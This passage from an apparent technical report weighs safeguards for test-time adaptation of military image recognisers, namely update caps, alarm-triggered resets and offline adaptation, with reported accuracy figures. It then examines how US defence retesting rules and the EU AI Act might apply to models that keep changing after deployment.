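Two results indirectly support capping the number of updates. Nado and colleagues lost little performance when they froze the batch statistics after the first batch, and in several tests Tent's calibration error grew with the number of updates. A cap doesn't need labels while the system runs, but someone has to choose it beforehand. The cap also leaves the first updates exposed to poisoning.

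Lee and colleagues tested resets triggered by an alarm. Their rule restores the source weights when five successive accuracy estimates are lower than the five before, or when the estimate falls below 20%. Average accuracy over six methods rose by 11.7 points, more than the 8.7 points from resetting exactly when the corruption changed. The gain came almost entirely from two fragile methods, Tent (36.8 points) and EATA (48.6), while SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA, which were already stable, lost between 5.0 and 6.0 points. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether resets also made confidence more reliable.

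The most cautious design adapts only offline. The system collects images in the field, and engineers adapt a copy of the model and test it on labelled examples before release. This allows a proper calibration check and a chance to find poisoned images. It also gives up the main advantage of test-time adaptation, since conditions such as fog may have changed by the time the new version arrives. None of the experiments described here compares offline adaptation with the other designs.

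### Rules on retesting

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last revised in 2023, covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. A recogniser that only flags vehicles for an analyst may fall outside it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must go through testing and evaluation again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.

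It's unclear how this rule applies to TTA. With batches of 64 images at 30 frames per second, Tent updates the model about every two seconds, and nobody can retest a weapon that often. If each update counts as a change of operating state, the rule effectively allows only offline adaptation. A looser reading would let the department test the adaptation procedure once, within fixed limits.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military to speed up its adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The order gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It isn't clear whether a revised version is in force.

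Under newer guidance on counter-drone weapons, the services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to a department release reprinted as The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. An adapting model keeps the same software while its behaviour changes, so an official could plausibly classify it as either unchanged or materially changed. Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

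A Pentagon software rule that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers code, not model weights, but a similar rule for weights would prohibit unsupervised updates in the field.

The European Union's AI Act, which excludes systems used only for military purposes, requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If a system continues to learn after deployment, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For TTA, a provider would probably have to specify in advance which parameters may change and by how much, and show that the system still performs acceptably within those limits.
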